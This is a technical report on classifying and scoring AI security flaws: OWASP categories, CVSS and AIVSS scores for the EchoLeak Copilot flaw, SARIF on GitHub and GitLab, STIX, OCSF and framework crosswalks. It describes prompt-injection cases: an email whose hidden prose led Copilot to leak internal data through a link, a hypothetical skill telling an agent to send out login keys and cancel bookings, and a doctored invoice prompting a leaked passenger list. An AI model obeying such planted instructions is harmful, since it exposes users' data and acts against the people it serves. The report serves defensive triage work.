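Suppose a company's ticket system allows only one OWASP category per flaw, and sends LLM01 tickets to the team that runs the assistant, LLM02 tickets to the privacy office and LLM10 tickets to the web developers. All three have work to do on a flaw like EchoLeak, but only one will receive the ticket. The monthly chart will also count the flaw as either an injection or a leak, depending on who chose the category.

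The repair doesn't point to a single correct label either. Reddy and Gujral describe reported changes that limit Copilot's use of outside messages and others that remove certain links and images from those messages. The first group mainly concerns what Copilot may combine, and the second addresses a way data can leave.

If a system can store only one label, its owner can at least follow a consistent rule, such as labelling the first step of the attack and listing the rest in the description. A CVE record can include several weaknesses, like the two listed for the Apache Tomcat flaw, so Microsoft chose to list only one CWE.

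Ravia wants more precise categories instead. He compares "prompt injection" to "buffer overflow", a broad class of memory errors. Once security engineers had a name for one variety, the stack overflow, they could develop a defence, the stack canary, which is a value in memory that shows when an overflow has overwritten it. In the same way, a defender looking for a "scope violation" would check whether an outside email is an attempt to use internal data, even if nothing in the email looks like an attack.

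The comparison is reasonable, but naming a type of attack doesn't defend against it. Aim Security also had a commercial reason to promote the term, because Ravia's article advertises a guardrail that Aim Labs developed against scope violations. Willison's trifecta leads to similar advice without a new category of attack, since removing one of its three conditions stops the data from leaving by this method.

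### Why Microsoft scored it 9.3 and the US database 7.5

GCVE's copy of the record includes two CVSS version 3.1 scores. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 (Critical), and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, rated it 7.5 (High). The scores differ on two of the eight inputs.

| Input | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (where the attacker can be) | Network | Network |
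| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None |
| **Scope** | **Changed** | **Unchanged** |
| Confidentiality impact | High | High |
| **Integrity impact** | **Low** | **None** |
| Availability impact | None | None |
| Exploitability subscore | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact subscore | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| **Base score** | **9.3** | **7.5** |

CVSS converts each word into a number. For the three impacts, High is 0.56, Low is 0.22 and None is 0. The formula first combines them:

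combined impact = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability).

NVD's inputs give 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1 = 0.56. When scope is unchanged, the formula multiplies this by 6.42, which gives an impact subscore of 3.60. Adding the exploitability subscore of 3.89 gives 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

Microsoft's inputs give 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1 = 0.657. A changed scope requires a different formula for the impact subscore:

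7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)<sup>15</sup> = 4.72.

It also multiplies the total by 1.08. The result is 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) = 9.30, or 9.3.

Changing only the scope in NVD's version would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and changing only the integrity impact would raise it to 8.2. Critical ratings start at 9.0, so Microsoft's score is Critical only because Microsoft differs from NVD on both inputs.

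Scope measures whether a flaw in one component affects resources that a different security authority controls. The record includes no reasons for either choice. Microsoft may have treated Copilot and the files it reads as separate, while NVD may have treated Microsoft 365 as one system. For integrity, Microsoft may have counted the attacker's influence on Copilot's answer, while NVD may have considered only whether the attacker could alter stored data. Ravia goes further than both and claims a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity, but he describes stealing data, not changing it.

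The user interaction input may be just as debatable, even though Microsoft and NVD agree on it. Both chose "none", but the attack works only after an employee asks Copilot something. With "required", Microsoft's score would have been 8.2 and NVD's 6.5, which is only Medium. "None" is still a fair reading, because the employee is using Copilot normally and doesn't have to do anything for the attacker.

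Microsoft's record also includes three inputs that may change over time: no proven exploit, an official fix and a confirmed report. Applying them lowers the score from 9.3, the only figure most people will see, to 8.1 (9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1 = 8.04, rounded up).

The disagreement also appears in other databases. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 9.3 and the old weakness, CWE-77, in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The security vendor Aqua Security lists 7.5 and CWE-74 on its own page, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). A company that uses INCIBE and one that uses Aqua could give the same flaw different priorities and file it under different weaknesses, even if both copy their source correctly. A severity score therefore needs its scorer and CVSS version beside it, just as a label needs its edition.

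### What AIVSS adds to CVSS

CVSS does not measure how much an AI agent can do after an attacker has misled it. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to include this. The project announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). Spektion, a security vendor, still gave 0.8 as the current version in mid-2026.

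AIVSS starts with a CVSS score and fills part of the gap between that score and 10. An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors: autonomy, tools, control by natural language, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changeable identity, work with other agents and ability to modify itself. The formula is

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (*F* / 10) × *T*] × *M*.

*F* is the sum of the ten factors. *T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if no exploit is known. *M* is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

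Neither 9.3 nor 7.5 is a valid starting point, because AIVSS requires CVSS version 4.0, and INCIBE lists EchoLeak's version 4.0 score as pending. One of OWASP's worked examples is fairly similar. An employee poisons the database from which a public-relations agent retrieves material, and the agent leaks internal data. Unlike EchoLeak's attacker, this one is an insider with high privileges, so the CVSS score is only 5.8. The factors add up to 7.5, a demonstration exists and mitigations are weak:

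AIVSS = [5.8 + 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97] × 1 = 8.86, or 8.9.

The flaw rises from Medium to High. Strong mitigations would reduce the result to 5.9, close to the original score.

The calculation depends on judgments that another assessor could reverse. OWASP gives a full point for self-modification because the agent retrieves poisoned material. But under OWASP's own scoring guide, only agents that can change their tools or control flow, or generate and run code, get the full point. An agent that only reads a database should score 0, which would reduce *F* to 6.5 and the result to 8.4.

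The formula also narrows the differences between flaws' scores. With this agent's factors, every flaw with a CVSS score of 6.2 or more becomes Critical, and a 1.8-point gap between two CVSS scores shrinks to about 0.5. OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores or rank flaws by decimals within a severity band. A large increase from the CVSS score to the AIVSS score is more useful as a sign that the agent has too much freedom, and OWASP advises restricting its tools, memory or autonomy in such cases.

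The AIVSS document has its own list of ten agentic risks. The tenth, Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation, includes an email attack very similar to EchoLeak. The closest equivalent in OWASP's better-known agentic list, Agent Goal Hijack, is listed first.

### What CVE and CWE can record

The CVE Program accepts flaws that exist only on a provider's servers. EchoLeak's record has the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", and so does GCVE's entry for CVE-2025-53774, another information disclosure flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The tag means customers don't need to look for a vulnerable copy on their own computers.

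The rest of the format works better for software that customers install. The EchoLeak record gives the affected version as a dash, since Copilot has no version number that a customer could check. It gives no fix date or period of exposure, so a customer who wants to know which old logs to search has to read the researchers' account. Automated services can also misread such a record. Genevois Informatique's page lists the flaw as having no vendor fix, more than a year after Microsoft fixed it. GCVE's page shows a 7 percent chance that the flaw would be exploited within 30 days of 16 November 2026, as estimated by a model called EPSS.

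CVE's rule of one record per vulnerability is also hard to apply to a chain. Ravia counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main attack, but Microsoft published one identifier. A single identifier is convenient for anyone searching for EchoLeak, but less so for an engineer checking whether another product has only one of the three vulnerabilities.

The record doesn't show how often the attack worked. Copilot had to retrieve the right email before it could follow the instructions, and Ravia reports that the researchers' method made retrieval more likely but doesn't give a success rate. CVSS 3.1 rates attack complexity as low only when an attacker can expect repeated success, which is hard to judge when a model's responses vary. A vendor could give a success rate in the CVE description, but the description is free text, so software can't sort or compare flaws by that rate. The unpredictability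 factor in AIVSS measures the agent's general behaviour and always increases the score, so it can't distinguish an attack that works once in twenty attempts from one that works every time.

CWE has started to add weaknesses written for AI. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) cites CWE-1427 as its entry for prompt injection. CWE advises choosing the most specific entry the evidence supports, which would favour CWE-1427 for EchoLeak. But in February 2026 Microsoft changed EchoLeak's entry from Command Injection (CWE-77) to the broader Injection. It left CVE-2025-53774 under CWE-77, so a search for either category finds only one of the two Copilot flaws.

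CWE-74 may still describe part of EchoLeak well. It covers products that fail to make "special elements" harmless before passing them to another component. The email had no special characters to remove, because it was ordinary prose that seemed to address a human reader. But Copilot's answer contained a formatted web address that the employee's software acted on. On that reading, CWE-74 covers the unsafe output, CWE-1427 covers the injected instructions, and a full record would list both.

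The choice also affects how the flaw translates to other frameworks. Singh and colleagues map prompt injection in OWASP's 2025 edition to five CWE entries, including CWE-77 and CWE-1427 but not CWE-74. A program using their table would have connected EchoLeak with prompt injection before Microsoft's change but would not now. Singh and colleagues found no CWE equivalent for misinformation because they attribute it to how models generate text, not to a classical programming defect.

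## From scanner output to reports, code platforms and monitoring systems

A correct label can be lost before anyone reads it, because each program that receives a finding keeps only the fields it supports. Many of these programs are older than the AI frameworks and have no field for an ATLAS or OWASP code.

### A poisoned skill in a scanner's output

Suppose the travel agency's developers want to give their agent a skill for comparing fares, but one line of the skill's instructions tells the agent to send the user's login keys to an outside address. Cisco's free Skill Scanner looks for such lines before anyone installs the skill. It uses fixed patterns and checks the skill's code, and users can add a language model as another check. Since the model's results may vary, the scanner can run it several times and keep only the findings that appear in most runs.

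The agency stores its skills on GitHub, where developers keep and review code. Cisco's *GitHub Actions* provides a workflow that runs the scanner whenever somebody changes a skill. The workflow then writes the findings to a file and uploads it to GitHub's code-scanning page.

The file is in SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format. OASIS, a standards body, made version 2.1.0 a standard in March 2020. Static analysis tools examine code without running it, and OASIS wanted to make it cheaper to combine the results of several such tools. A shortened, hypothetical SARIF record of the agency's finding might look like this:

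```json
{
  "tool": { "driver": {
    "name": "skill-scanner",
    "version": "2.0.11",
    "rules": [{
      "id": "HIDDEN-INSTRUCTION",
      "properties": {
        "tags": ["security", "AML.T0110", "LLM01:2026"],
        "security-severity": "9.1" }
    }]
  }},
  "taxonomies": [{ "name": "MITRE ATLAS", "version": "2026.07" }],
  "results": [{
    "ruleId": "HIDDEN-INSTRUCTION",
    "level": "error",
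    "message": { "text": "Skill sends login keys to an outside address." },
    "locations": [{ "physicalLocation": {
      "artifactLocation": { "uri": "skills/fares/SKILL.md" },
      "region": { "startLine": 42 } }}],
    "taxa": [{ "id": "AML.T0110",
               "toolComponent": { "name": "MITRE ATLAS" } }]
  }]
}
```

The rule describes a type of problem, and the result describes one case of it. The rule's identifier, HIDDEN-INSTRUCTION, connects the two and is the scanner's private name for the problem.

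The record has public labels in its tags, which are plain text attached to the rule, and in its "taxa" field, which is more precise. According to a copy of the SARIF schema on Hugging Face, "taxa" contains references to the taxonomy entries that apply to a result. Here it points to an entry in MITRE ATLAS, and the "taxonomies" field gives the edition. SARIF can therefore record which framework and edition a label came from, for OWASP as well as ATLAS.

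Cisco's README and workflow guide don't list the SARIF fields that Skill Scanner fills, so a user has to open an exported file to see whether it includes "taxa". The scanner classifies threats with Cisco's own codes by default, but users can replace both the taxonomy and the threat mapping for a single run, so two files from the same version of the scanner may use different codes. Cisco's workflow also reinstalls the scanner on every run, and the standalone version of the workflow doesn't specify which release to install. If a new release changes the codes, the agency's labels will change even if nobody at the agency has edited them.

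### What GitHub and GitLab keep

GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning* lists every field that GitHub uses and explains that GitHub ignores the rest. GitLab's *SARIF reports* shows that GitLab accepts the same files but handles them differently.

| Part of the sample record | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Rule identifier | Lets users filter by it | Makes it the finding's main identifier |
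| ATLAS and OWASP tags | Lets users filter by them | Looks only for CVE and CWE numbers |
| "taxa" and the ATLAS edition | Ignores both | Has no matching field |
| Severity score of 9.1 | Shows Critical | Shows Critical |
| File and line | Marks the line in the code | Uses them to tell findings apart |

Neither platform, therefore, uses the most precise label in the file. A vendor that wants its ATLAS codes to reach GitHub users has to put them in the tags, where nothing connects them to ATLAS. GitHub's filter treats "AML.T0110", "atlas:AML.T0110" and "T0110" as three unrelated words. Tags also don't have to name a framework. In Cisco's *Scanner catalog*, a sample record for a finding of unsafe command execution has only one tag, "codeguard", which is also the name of the scanner.

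GitHub keeps only ten tags per rule and rejects a file that has more than twenty on any rule. Cisco maps Template Injection to ten public codes. Cisco's own code and the tag "security" bring the total to twelve, so GitHub would drop two. If one of those is the NIST code, a search for that code will miss the finding, even though the scanner labelled it correctly.

GitLab reads tags more narrowly, which can put a finding in the wrong category. It files a finding with a CVE number under dependency scanning, one with any of nine CWE numbers under secret detection, and everything else under static testing. One of the nine is CWE-522, Insufficiently Protected Credentials. If Skill Scanner tagged the fares skill with that number because it steals login keys, GitLab would list the skill among passwords that developers had left in their code. The company's rules for leaked passwords would then apply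 to an attack on an agent.

Palo Alto Networks' *Technical requirements and SARIF specifications* describes a third approach, in which the platform derives an OWASP category from CWE tags. The sample record has no CWE tag, so it would probably get no OWASP category there, even though it is already tagged LLM01:2026.

Severity can also change during conversion. Skill Scanner has five levels, from info to critical, while SARIF's "level" field has only error, warning, note and none. GitLab turns "error" into High, so a critical finding without a numerical score loses a level. A score avoids this problem, but GitLab first looks for "rank", a SARIF field from 0 to 100 that a tool may use to sort its results by importance. If the sample record also had a rank of 35, GitLab would show the finding as Low, while GitHub, which doesn't use "rank", would still show Critical.

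GitLab can fail to show a scan's most serious findings even when the scanner works correctly. Cisco's workflow tells the scanner to exit with an error when it finds anything rated high or critical, which stops developers from merging the skill. This works on GitHub because Cisco's standalone workflow uploads the results file even if the scan step fails. But GitLab only processes findings from jobs that succeed. If the agency copied the scanner command to GitLab unchanged, minor findings would appear on the security page, but a scan with a critical finding would leave the page empty. GitLab's documentation explains how to catch the error code, but a team that doesn't know about the problem may not look for the fix.

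SARIF suits Skill Scanner because a skill is a set of files. It suits tests of a running AI system much less, because a flaw like the one the doctored invoice exposed is in the assistant's behaviour, not in a particular line of a file. GitHub doesn't display results without a location. GitLab skips them, and if it has to skip more than half the results in a SARIF file, it rejects the whole file. Suppose the agency combines 12 findings about skill files with 28 from attacks on the live assistant. GitLab would have to skip 28 of the 40, so it would reject the other 12 too. A testing tool could avoid this by giving the file of test prompts as the location, but developers would then see an alert about the test instead of the assistant.

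### Duplicates and accidental merges

Platforms try to show each flaw once, however often a scanner reports it. Labels alone are a bad way to do this. Suppose the fares skill has a second hidden instruction on line 88, which tells the agent to cancel bookings. The agency also runs SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA that *AI Agent Skill Security Scanners* presents alongside Cisco's as an open-source tool with SARIF output. The two scanners produce three records between them (the labels are hypothetical):

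| Record | Scanner | Flaw | Label (ATLAS 2026.07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Skill Scanner | Line 42, sends login keys | AML.T0110, AI Agent Tool Poisoning |
| B | Skill Scanner | Line 88, cancels bookings | AML.T0110, AI Agent Tool Poisoning |
| C | SkillSpector | Line 42, sends login keys | AML.T0051.001, Indirect injection |

A program that keeps one record per label will delete B as a duplicate of A and keep C. That leaves two records, which happens to match the number of flaws, but both are about line 42. The agency could remove that line, close both tickets and install a skill that still cancels its customers' bookings.

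GitLab combines the report type, rule identifier, file and line numbers, not the public label, so it would keep all three records. Duplicates waste time, but keeping them is safer than deleting a finding and leaving its flaw in place. If the scanner gives a file without line numbers, however, GitLab can't tell A from B. It keeps the first and discards the other without a warning, and the discarded record doesn't count towards the share of skipped results. A scanner that uses a language model to judge a whole file could easily produce records without line numbers.

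GitHub uses a fingerprint computed from the affected line to recognise a finding after somebody edits another part of the file. The rule identifier also has to stay the same, which is a good reason for a scanner not to use a framework's codes as identifiers. If a vendor had named a rule LLM07 and renamed it LLM08 for OWASP's 2026 edition, GitHub could treat every old finding as new. Moving a file has a similar effect, because GitHub closes the old alert and opens another.

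Neither platform would match A and C as the same flaw. GitLab also doesn't match findings from its own scanners against those in SARIF files. Someone has to compare the line and the evidence.

### From Cisco AI Defense to Splunk

Skill Scanner checks files before use. Cisco AI Defense also monitors live applications, and its alerts can go to Splunk Enterprise Security, a Cisco-owned monitoring platform that collects records from across an organisation. Splunk's *Understanding and defending against threats to AI apps* describes how an app called Cisco Security Cloud imports the alerts and maps them to Splunk's Common Information Model, a set of standard field names for records from different products. Splunk can then link the alerts with other records, show them on dashboards and add them to an analyst's queue. Splunk also includes a ready-made search for possible attacks on AI models.

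This could help the travel agency considerably. AI Defense might report that an invoice contained a hidden instruction, while the mail server's log shows a message to an unfamiliar address four seconds later. Neither record proves a leak, but an analyst who has both can reconstruct most of the attack. The analyst has to match the records by time and account rather than by a shared label, because the mail server has no label for prompt injection.

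Splunk's article lists four uses for standard labels: classifying alerts, setting priorities, talking to people outside the security team and writing new detections. It doesn't explain which Splunk field receives Cisco's code or any public code mapped to it. A customer can check by sending one known test attack through AI Defense and searching Splunk for the expected code. If the search finds nothing, the label is probably in a general text field or didn't reach Splunk.

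The article's account of the frameworks should be read with some caution. It cites the 2023 edition of NIST AI 100-2, which the 2025 edition replaced, and describes Cisco's taxonomy as designed to be mutually exclusive, although Cisco later had to remove overlap from it.

### STIX and OCSF

Companies that don't want to depend on one vendor's connection can use a common format. STIX carries threat intelligence (information about attackers, their software and their methods). OCSF carries security events and findings, with the separate fields for attack, impact and evidence described earlier. SARIF can hold labels from any framework, but STIX and OCSF don't support ATLAS and OWASP equally well.

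| Format | Place for an ATLAS label | Place for an OWASP label | Place for the edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARIF 2.1.0 | Taxonomy reference or tag | Taxonomy reference or tag | With the taxonomy |
| STIX 2.1 | Attack pattern | General external reference | On the ATLAS collection, not the technique |
| OCSF 1.5.0 | Attack object | None in the attack object | "Version" field, recommended |

In STIX, each ATLAS technique is an "attack pattern", the same type of object that ATT&CK uses. The threat-intelligence company dogesec examined the STIX data for ATLAS 4.7.0. Each technique had its code, a unique identifier and two dates, but no ATLAS version. The version appeared only in the descriptions of the whole collection and its matrix. The collection's version field contained "0.1", so a program that read the version from this field would record 0.1 instead of 4.7.0. A company that shared a single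 technique would not pass on any version.

An OWASP code can go in a STIX external reference, which consists mainly of a source name and an identifier. But STIX has no special object for OWASP risks, so the sender and the recipient have to agree on the source name. If the sender writes "owasp-llm" and the recipient searches for an exact match to "OWASP Top 10", the search will miss the reference.

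An older version of OCSF's attack object, shown at Query, covered only ATT&CK. Tenzir describes the object in version 1.5.0 as covering both ATT&CK and ATLAS, with fields for the tactic, technique, sub-technique and mitigation. The version field can hold the edition of either framework, but no field names the framework, so a program has to recognise ATLAS by the prefix "AML". The one-click attack on OpenClaw needs labels from both frameworks, so each label should have its own attack object. Otherwise a single edition number would have to serve for both.

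For findings in OCSF 1.7.0, Tenzir lists a unique identifier as required and attack labels as optional, so a finding with no label is still valid. The same label can also appear twice. According to Tenzir, if a product blocks attacks as well as detecting them, its attack information should also be copied into the finding's details. A dashboard that counts labels in every field would then count one blocked injection twice.

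The recipient may also use an older version of the format than the sender. Elastic's *Amazon Security Lake* describes an importer that uses OCSF 1.1.0 and flattens many objects after two or three levels. An ATLAS code is on the fourth level, below the finding's details, the list of attacks and the technique. The importer may keep the code as text, but a dashboard that reads only a technique field could leave it out. Google Cloud's *AttackDetails* has fields for tactics, techniques and an edition, but defines them only for ATT&CK. Software that looks up an ATLAS code such as AML.T0110 in ATT&CK won't find it.

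OWASP codes and private codes usually have to go in a general field. Cisco's *XDR Detection Findings*, which covers exports from another of its security products, puts vendor-specific data in a field called "unmapped". This is better than deleting the data, but other companies have no reason to build dashboards that read that field. According to lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a development version of OCSF, 1.9.0, has a profile for AI operations that covers models, retrieval systems and agents, so future records may at least describe the AI system more fully.

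### HackerOne's mapped reports

Some findings go to a person instead of a program. HackerOne's customers receive a written report of each AI red-teaming engagement, with every accepted finding labelled under several frameworks. Gautam lists OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications and its 2026 list for agents as the taxonomies for classifying findings. The report also maps findings to ATLAS and to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which describes how an organisation should manage risk rather than cataloguing attacks.

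After HackerOne accepts a finding, software automatically looks up the corresponding entries in the other frameworks and adds them to the report. Gautam doesn't explain whether a tester or a program chooses the first category, or how much of the evidence the software uses. Any mistake in that category carries over to the cross-references. If a tester files the doctored invoice as Misinformation, the report may end up with three or four more wrong labels, and an auditor could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

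HackerOne claims that the mappings let compliance teams use findings without translating them by hand, prevent delays in audits and repairs, and give managers better documentation. The first claim is the easiest to believe, since a lookup table replaces that manual work, but faster repairs depend on who reads the report and what they do next.

Gautam also argues that forcing an attack on an agent into an older CWE or web category hides how the system failed. This describes GitLab's treatment of the sample record fairly well. A written report avoids the problem because it has room for several labels and an explanation. But nobody updates a written report, so a code without its year, such as LLM07, will mislead later readers. Dreadnode's testing software includes the year in its OWASP tag, LLM07:2025, but its ATLAS tag has no edition.

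### The fields a recipient needs

A recipient can reconstruct a finding from fewer fields than most of these formats offer. For the poisoned skill, eight are enough:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding identifier, tool and version | Finding 17, Skill Scanner 2.0.11 |
| Affected system and exact place | Fares skill, SKILL.md, line 42 |
| Time | 6 October 2026, 09:14 UTC |
| What happened, including the weakness and the consequence | A hidden line could make the agent send out login keys, because it may contact any address |
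| Evidence | The hidden line, which the model flagged in three runs of three |
| Each label, with its framework, edition, code and name | MITRE ATLAS 2026.07, AML.T0110, AI Agent Tool Poisoning |
| Origin of each label | The scanner's rule, not a person |
| Severity, with its scale and scorer | 9.1 out of 10, from the scanner's rule |

The place and the evidence distinguish line 42 from line 88. The edition and the name let a program translate a label or detect that it is wrong. The origin shows whether two labels are independent judgements or one came from a table. For a test of a live system, the place would be the assistant and the channel the attack came through, and the evidence would include the number of attempts and successes.

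Datadog goes further, with fields for the source's raw data, the original severity score and its CVSS vector, a line of text that lists the inputs to the score. For EchoLeak, the vectors would show that Microsoft and NVD disagreed about scope and integrity. The raw data lets a recipient recover anything a later program renamed, rescaled or cut.

Keeping the raw data from AI findings is risky because the evidence often contains whatever leaked. If the travel agency copies the assistant's email into GitHub, Splunk and a report for its insurer, the passenger list will be in three more places. The agency can instead store the full evidence once, with restricted access, and share only a link and a redacted extract elsewhere.

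## How OWASP, MOSAIC and NIST link one framework to another

A company whose dashboard uses OWASP codes can use a finding that has only an ATLAS label if a crosswalk connects the two frameworks. The quality of the translation depends on what the crosswalk records about each link, and many crosswalks record that two entries are related but not how.

### Five possible relations

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes the method NIST uses for mappings to its own cybersecurity and privacy publications. The mapper first writes down who will use the mapping and why, which types of entry it connects, which direction it runs and how complete it will be. The mapper then chooses a set of relations, tries them on a sample, asks other experts to review the sample and records a reason for every link.

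One set of relations comes from set theory. For security labels, the relation between entries A and B depends on whether every finding that belongs under A also belongs under B, and vice versa. The examples below are inferred from the entries' definitions.

| Relation of A to B | NIST's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | AML.T0051.001 and NISTAML.015, both indirect prompt injection |
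| Narrower | Subset of | LLM07:2025, System Prompt Leakage, and LLM08:2026, Hidden Context Exposure |
| Broader | Superset of | LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection, and AML.T0051.001 |
| Overlapping | Intersects with | AML.T0054, LLM Jailbreak, and AML.T0051.000, direct injection |
| None | No relationship | LLM06:2026, Unbounded Consumption, and AML.T0056, Extract LLM System Prompt |

The mapper also has to specify whether the comparison concerns the entries' wording, their meaning or the results of carrying them out. Scarfone and colleagues compare two nearly identical NIST requirements, one referring to "users" and the other to "individuals". The wording only overlaps, but the meaning is equal if both documents use the two words for the same people. OWASP's list and version 2 of Cisco's taxonomy both include a category called Excessive Agency, but the two categories only overlap in meaning.

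Scarfone and colleagues use the term "concept crosswalk" for a table that links entries without specifying how they relate. It is quick to make and works well as a reading list or a first draft. Anyone can reduce a more detailed mapping to a concept crosswalk by deleting the relations, but adding them later means rereading both entries for every link. A mapper who has already noticed that one entry is broader should therefore record that.

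### What "maps to" hides

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorts AI threats into nine domains and links them to other frameworks. Threats in the Misuse domain "map to" GOVERN 1.5 and MANAGE 2.3 in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The domain contains seven threats, including prompt injection, deepfakes and shadow AI (the use of AI tools that an employer hasn't approved). The mapping doesn't show whether both NIST entries help against all seven threats, or whether they prevent, detect or only document an attack. An auditor could mark prompt injection as dealt with because a company follows GOVERN 1.5, but couldn't use the mapping to check whether that was right.

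The five set relations don't solve this problem, because a control is not a broader or narrower type of attack. NIST has another set of relations for entries that help to achieve one another. One requirement may, for instance, be an example of how to meet another, an essential part of it or a prerequisite. These relations work between two lists of controls, but prompt injection is something a company wants to prevent. The mapper would first have to restate the risk as a goal, such as "documents cannot give the assistant instructions".

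Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no ready way to map a technology's components to threats and countermeasures. They allow custom relations but ask mappers to contact NIST before creating any. For AI risks, a custom set of relations could describe what each control does to an attack. The table applies this to the travel agency's doctored invoice. Instruction hierarchy comes from a NIST request for information about agent security (Federal Register, 2026).

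| Control | Effect on the attack | Possible relation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy, in which a model gives some sources of instructions priority over others | May stop the assistant from obeying the hidden line | Helps prevent |
| AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement (NIST SP 800-53, revision 5) | Can block an email to an unapproved address, even if the assistant obeys the line | Limits damage |
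| AI Telemetry Logging (ATLAS mitigation) | Records what the assistant did | Helps detect |

If the agency had only the third control, it could detect the loss of its passenger list but not prevent it. A bare crosswalk would still list a control against prompt injection, just as it would for a company with all three controls.

### Why two links don't make a third

Suppose a company labels its findings under three frameworks. Category A in the first framework has 100 findings, and 60 of them also belong to category B in the second. B has 200 findings, and 120 of them also belong to category C in the third. The share of A that belongs to C could be anything from none to all, so multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 to get 36 percent is not a reliable way to find it.

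C could contain all of A's findings or none of them. If none, the 60 findings that A shares with B are among the 80 in B that are outside C, and A's other 40 are outside C as well. If all, those 60 are among the 120 findings that B shares with C, and A's other 40 are in C but not in B.

The smallest number of A's findings that must belong to C is

max(0, |A ∩ B| + |B ∩ C| − |B|) = max(0, 60 + 120 − 200) = 0,

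where ∩ means "shared by both" and the bars mean "number of findings in". If 160 of B's findings belonged to C, at least 20 of A's would too. If B were narrower than C, all 200 would belong to C, and so would at least 60 of A's. A crosswalk that distinguishes "narrower" from "overlapping" therefore gives its users a guarantee that a bare one can't.

Following two accurate links in sequence can produce a wrong label when the first leads to a broader category and the second to a narrower one. OWASP's LLM01 is broader than both AML.T0051.001, indirect injection, and AML.T0051.000, direct injection. A program that translated an ATLAS label to OWASP and back could therefore turn an indirect injection into a direct one, and the travel agency would look for a malicious customer instead of a malicious document.

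The two links may also come from people with different purposes. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C, because each mapping depends on its own assumptions. A chain also breaks if one crosswalk ends at a 2025 OWASP code and the next starts at the 2026 code with the same number.

Software should use a direct link between two frameworks where one exists. If it has to follow a chain of links instead, the result is only a suggestion for somebody to check against the evidence, unless every relation in the chain is equal or runs in the same direction.

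### OWASP's crosswalk of 51 risks

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, dated 1 September 2026, connects 51 risks from four lists to 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU's AI Act and documents from NIST and the standards body ISO. OWASP suggests using the crosswalk to find controls for a risk, look for gaps in coverage and turn its guidance into a compliance programme.

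A table with 51 rows and 25 columns has 1,275 cells, and each cell may need several links. If an expert spent ten minutes on each cell, one pass would take more than 200 hours. The ATLAS column would also need checking every month.

OWASP's description of the crosswalk doesn't mention types of relation, so users have to judge the links for themselves. For example, OWASP's prompt injection entry, LLM01, is broader than the obvious ATLAS match, AML.T0051 (LLM Prompt Injection), despite their similar names. OWASP's 2025 edition treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and the 2026 edition still has no separate category for it, while ATLAS lists it separately as AML.T0054. A program can therefore safely translate AML.T0051 into LLM01, but somebody has to read the evidence before translating in the other direction.

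OWASP also describes the crosswalk as linking risks to "controls", but AML.T0051 is an attack. ATLAS does include controls, which it calls mitigations, and MITRE credits its Secure AI project with more than ten new ones. An ATLAS column could reasonably include both the attack and the defences against it, but users would have to tell them apart by a single letter in their codes.

AC-4 in SP 800-53 is a reasonable control to link to prompt injection, but it covers only part of the risk. It can keep the passenger list inside the company, but it can't stop a hidden instruction from making the assistant quote a customer the wrong fare, because no information leaves by a forbidden route. A company using the crosswalk to look for gaps could see AC-4 listed for prompt injection, confirm that it has the control and miss this part of the risk.

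OWASP's page does not list the individuals who wrote or reviewed the links. pkgstats' *genai security crosswalk*, a package listing, describes what appears to be an earlier version of the crosswalk. According to the listing, that version covered 41 entries from the 2025 LLM list, the agentic list and a list of 21 data-security risks. The listing gives editions for ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, but not for ATLAS, which changes much more often than either.

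The September version has ten more entries and one more list, which OWASP's page doesn't name. This version may include both editions of the LLM list, which would help anyone with old findings, as long as they checked the year.

The GenAI Security Crosswalk, the project behind the earlier version, also promises a fix or a public advisory within 30 days for confirmed security problems, and a correction notice if the fix requires major changes to a mapping file. This is useful, but it depends on somebody noticing the error. Scarfone and colleagues recommend having other experts review a sample of the mappings before the mapper does the rest, partly to reduce the effect of one person's bias.

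The appendix to OWASP's 2026 LLM list is more modest. It maps ten risks to nine frameworks and gives the edition of each. Some of its ATLAS links may have gone out of date almost immediately, since MITRE changed several techniques on 31 July and OWASP published the list on 3 August. By mid-November, the appendix was probably at least three ATLAS editions behind.

The appendix is the better source for checking an old finding, because it won't change after the finding's author has used it. The crosswalk covers more frameworks and OWASP can correct it at any time, so it is better for looking up controls. A vendor that copies links from the crosswalk should record the date it copied them, or its customers won't be able to reconstruct why a finding received its label.

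### MOSAIC and the shared taxonomy

MOSAIC, short for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination, brings together organisations that write AI security guidance. According to the founding announcement on GlobeNewswire (2026), it was formed on 21 April 2026 at a forum that OWASP's AI Exchange convened with the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. The *AI Exchange* maintains a 384-page guide to AI security and is separate from the OWASP project that produces the Top 10 lists.

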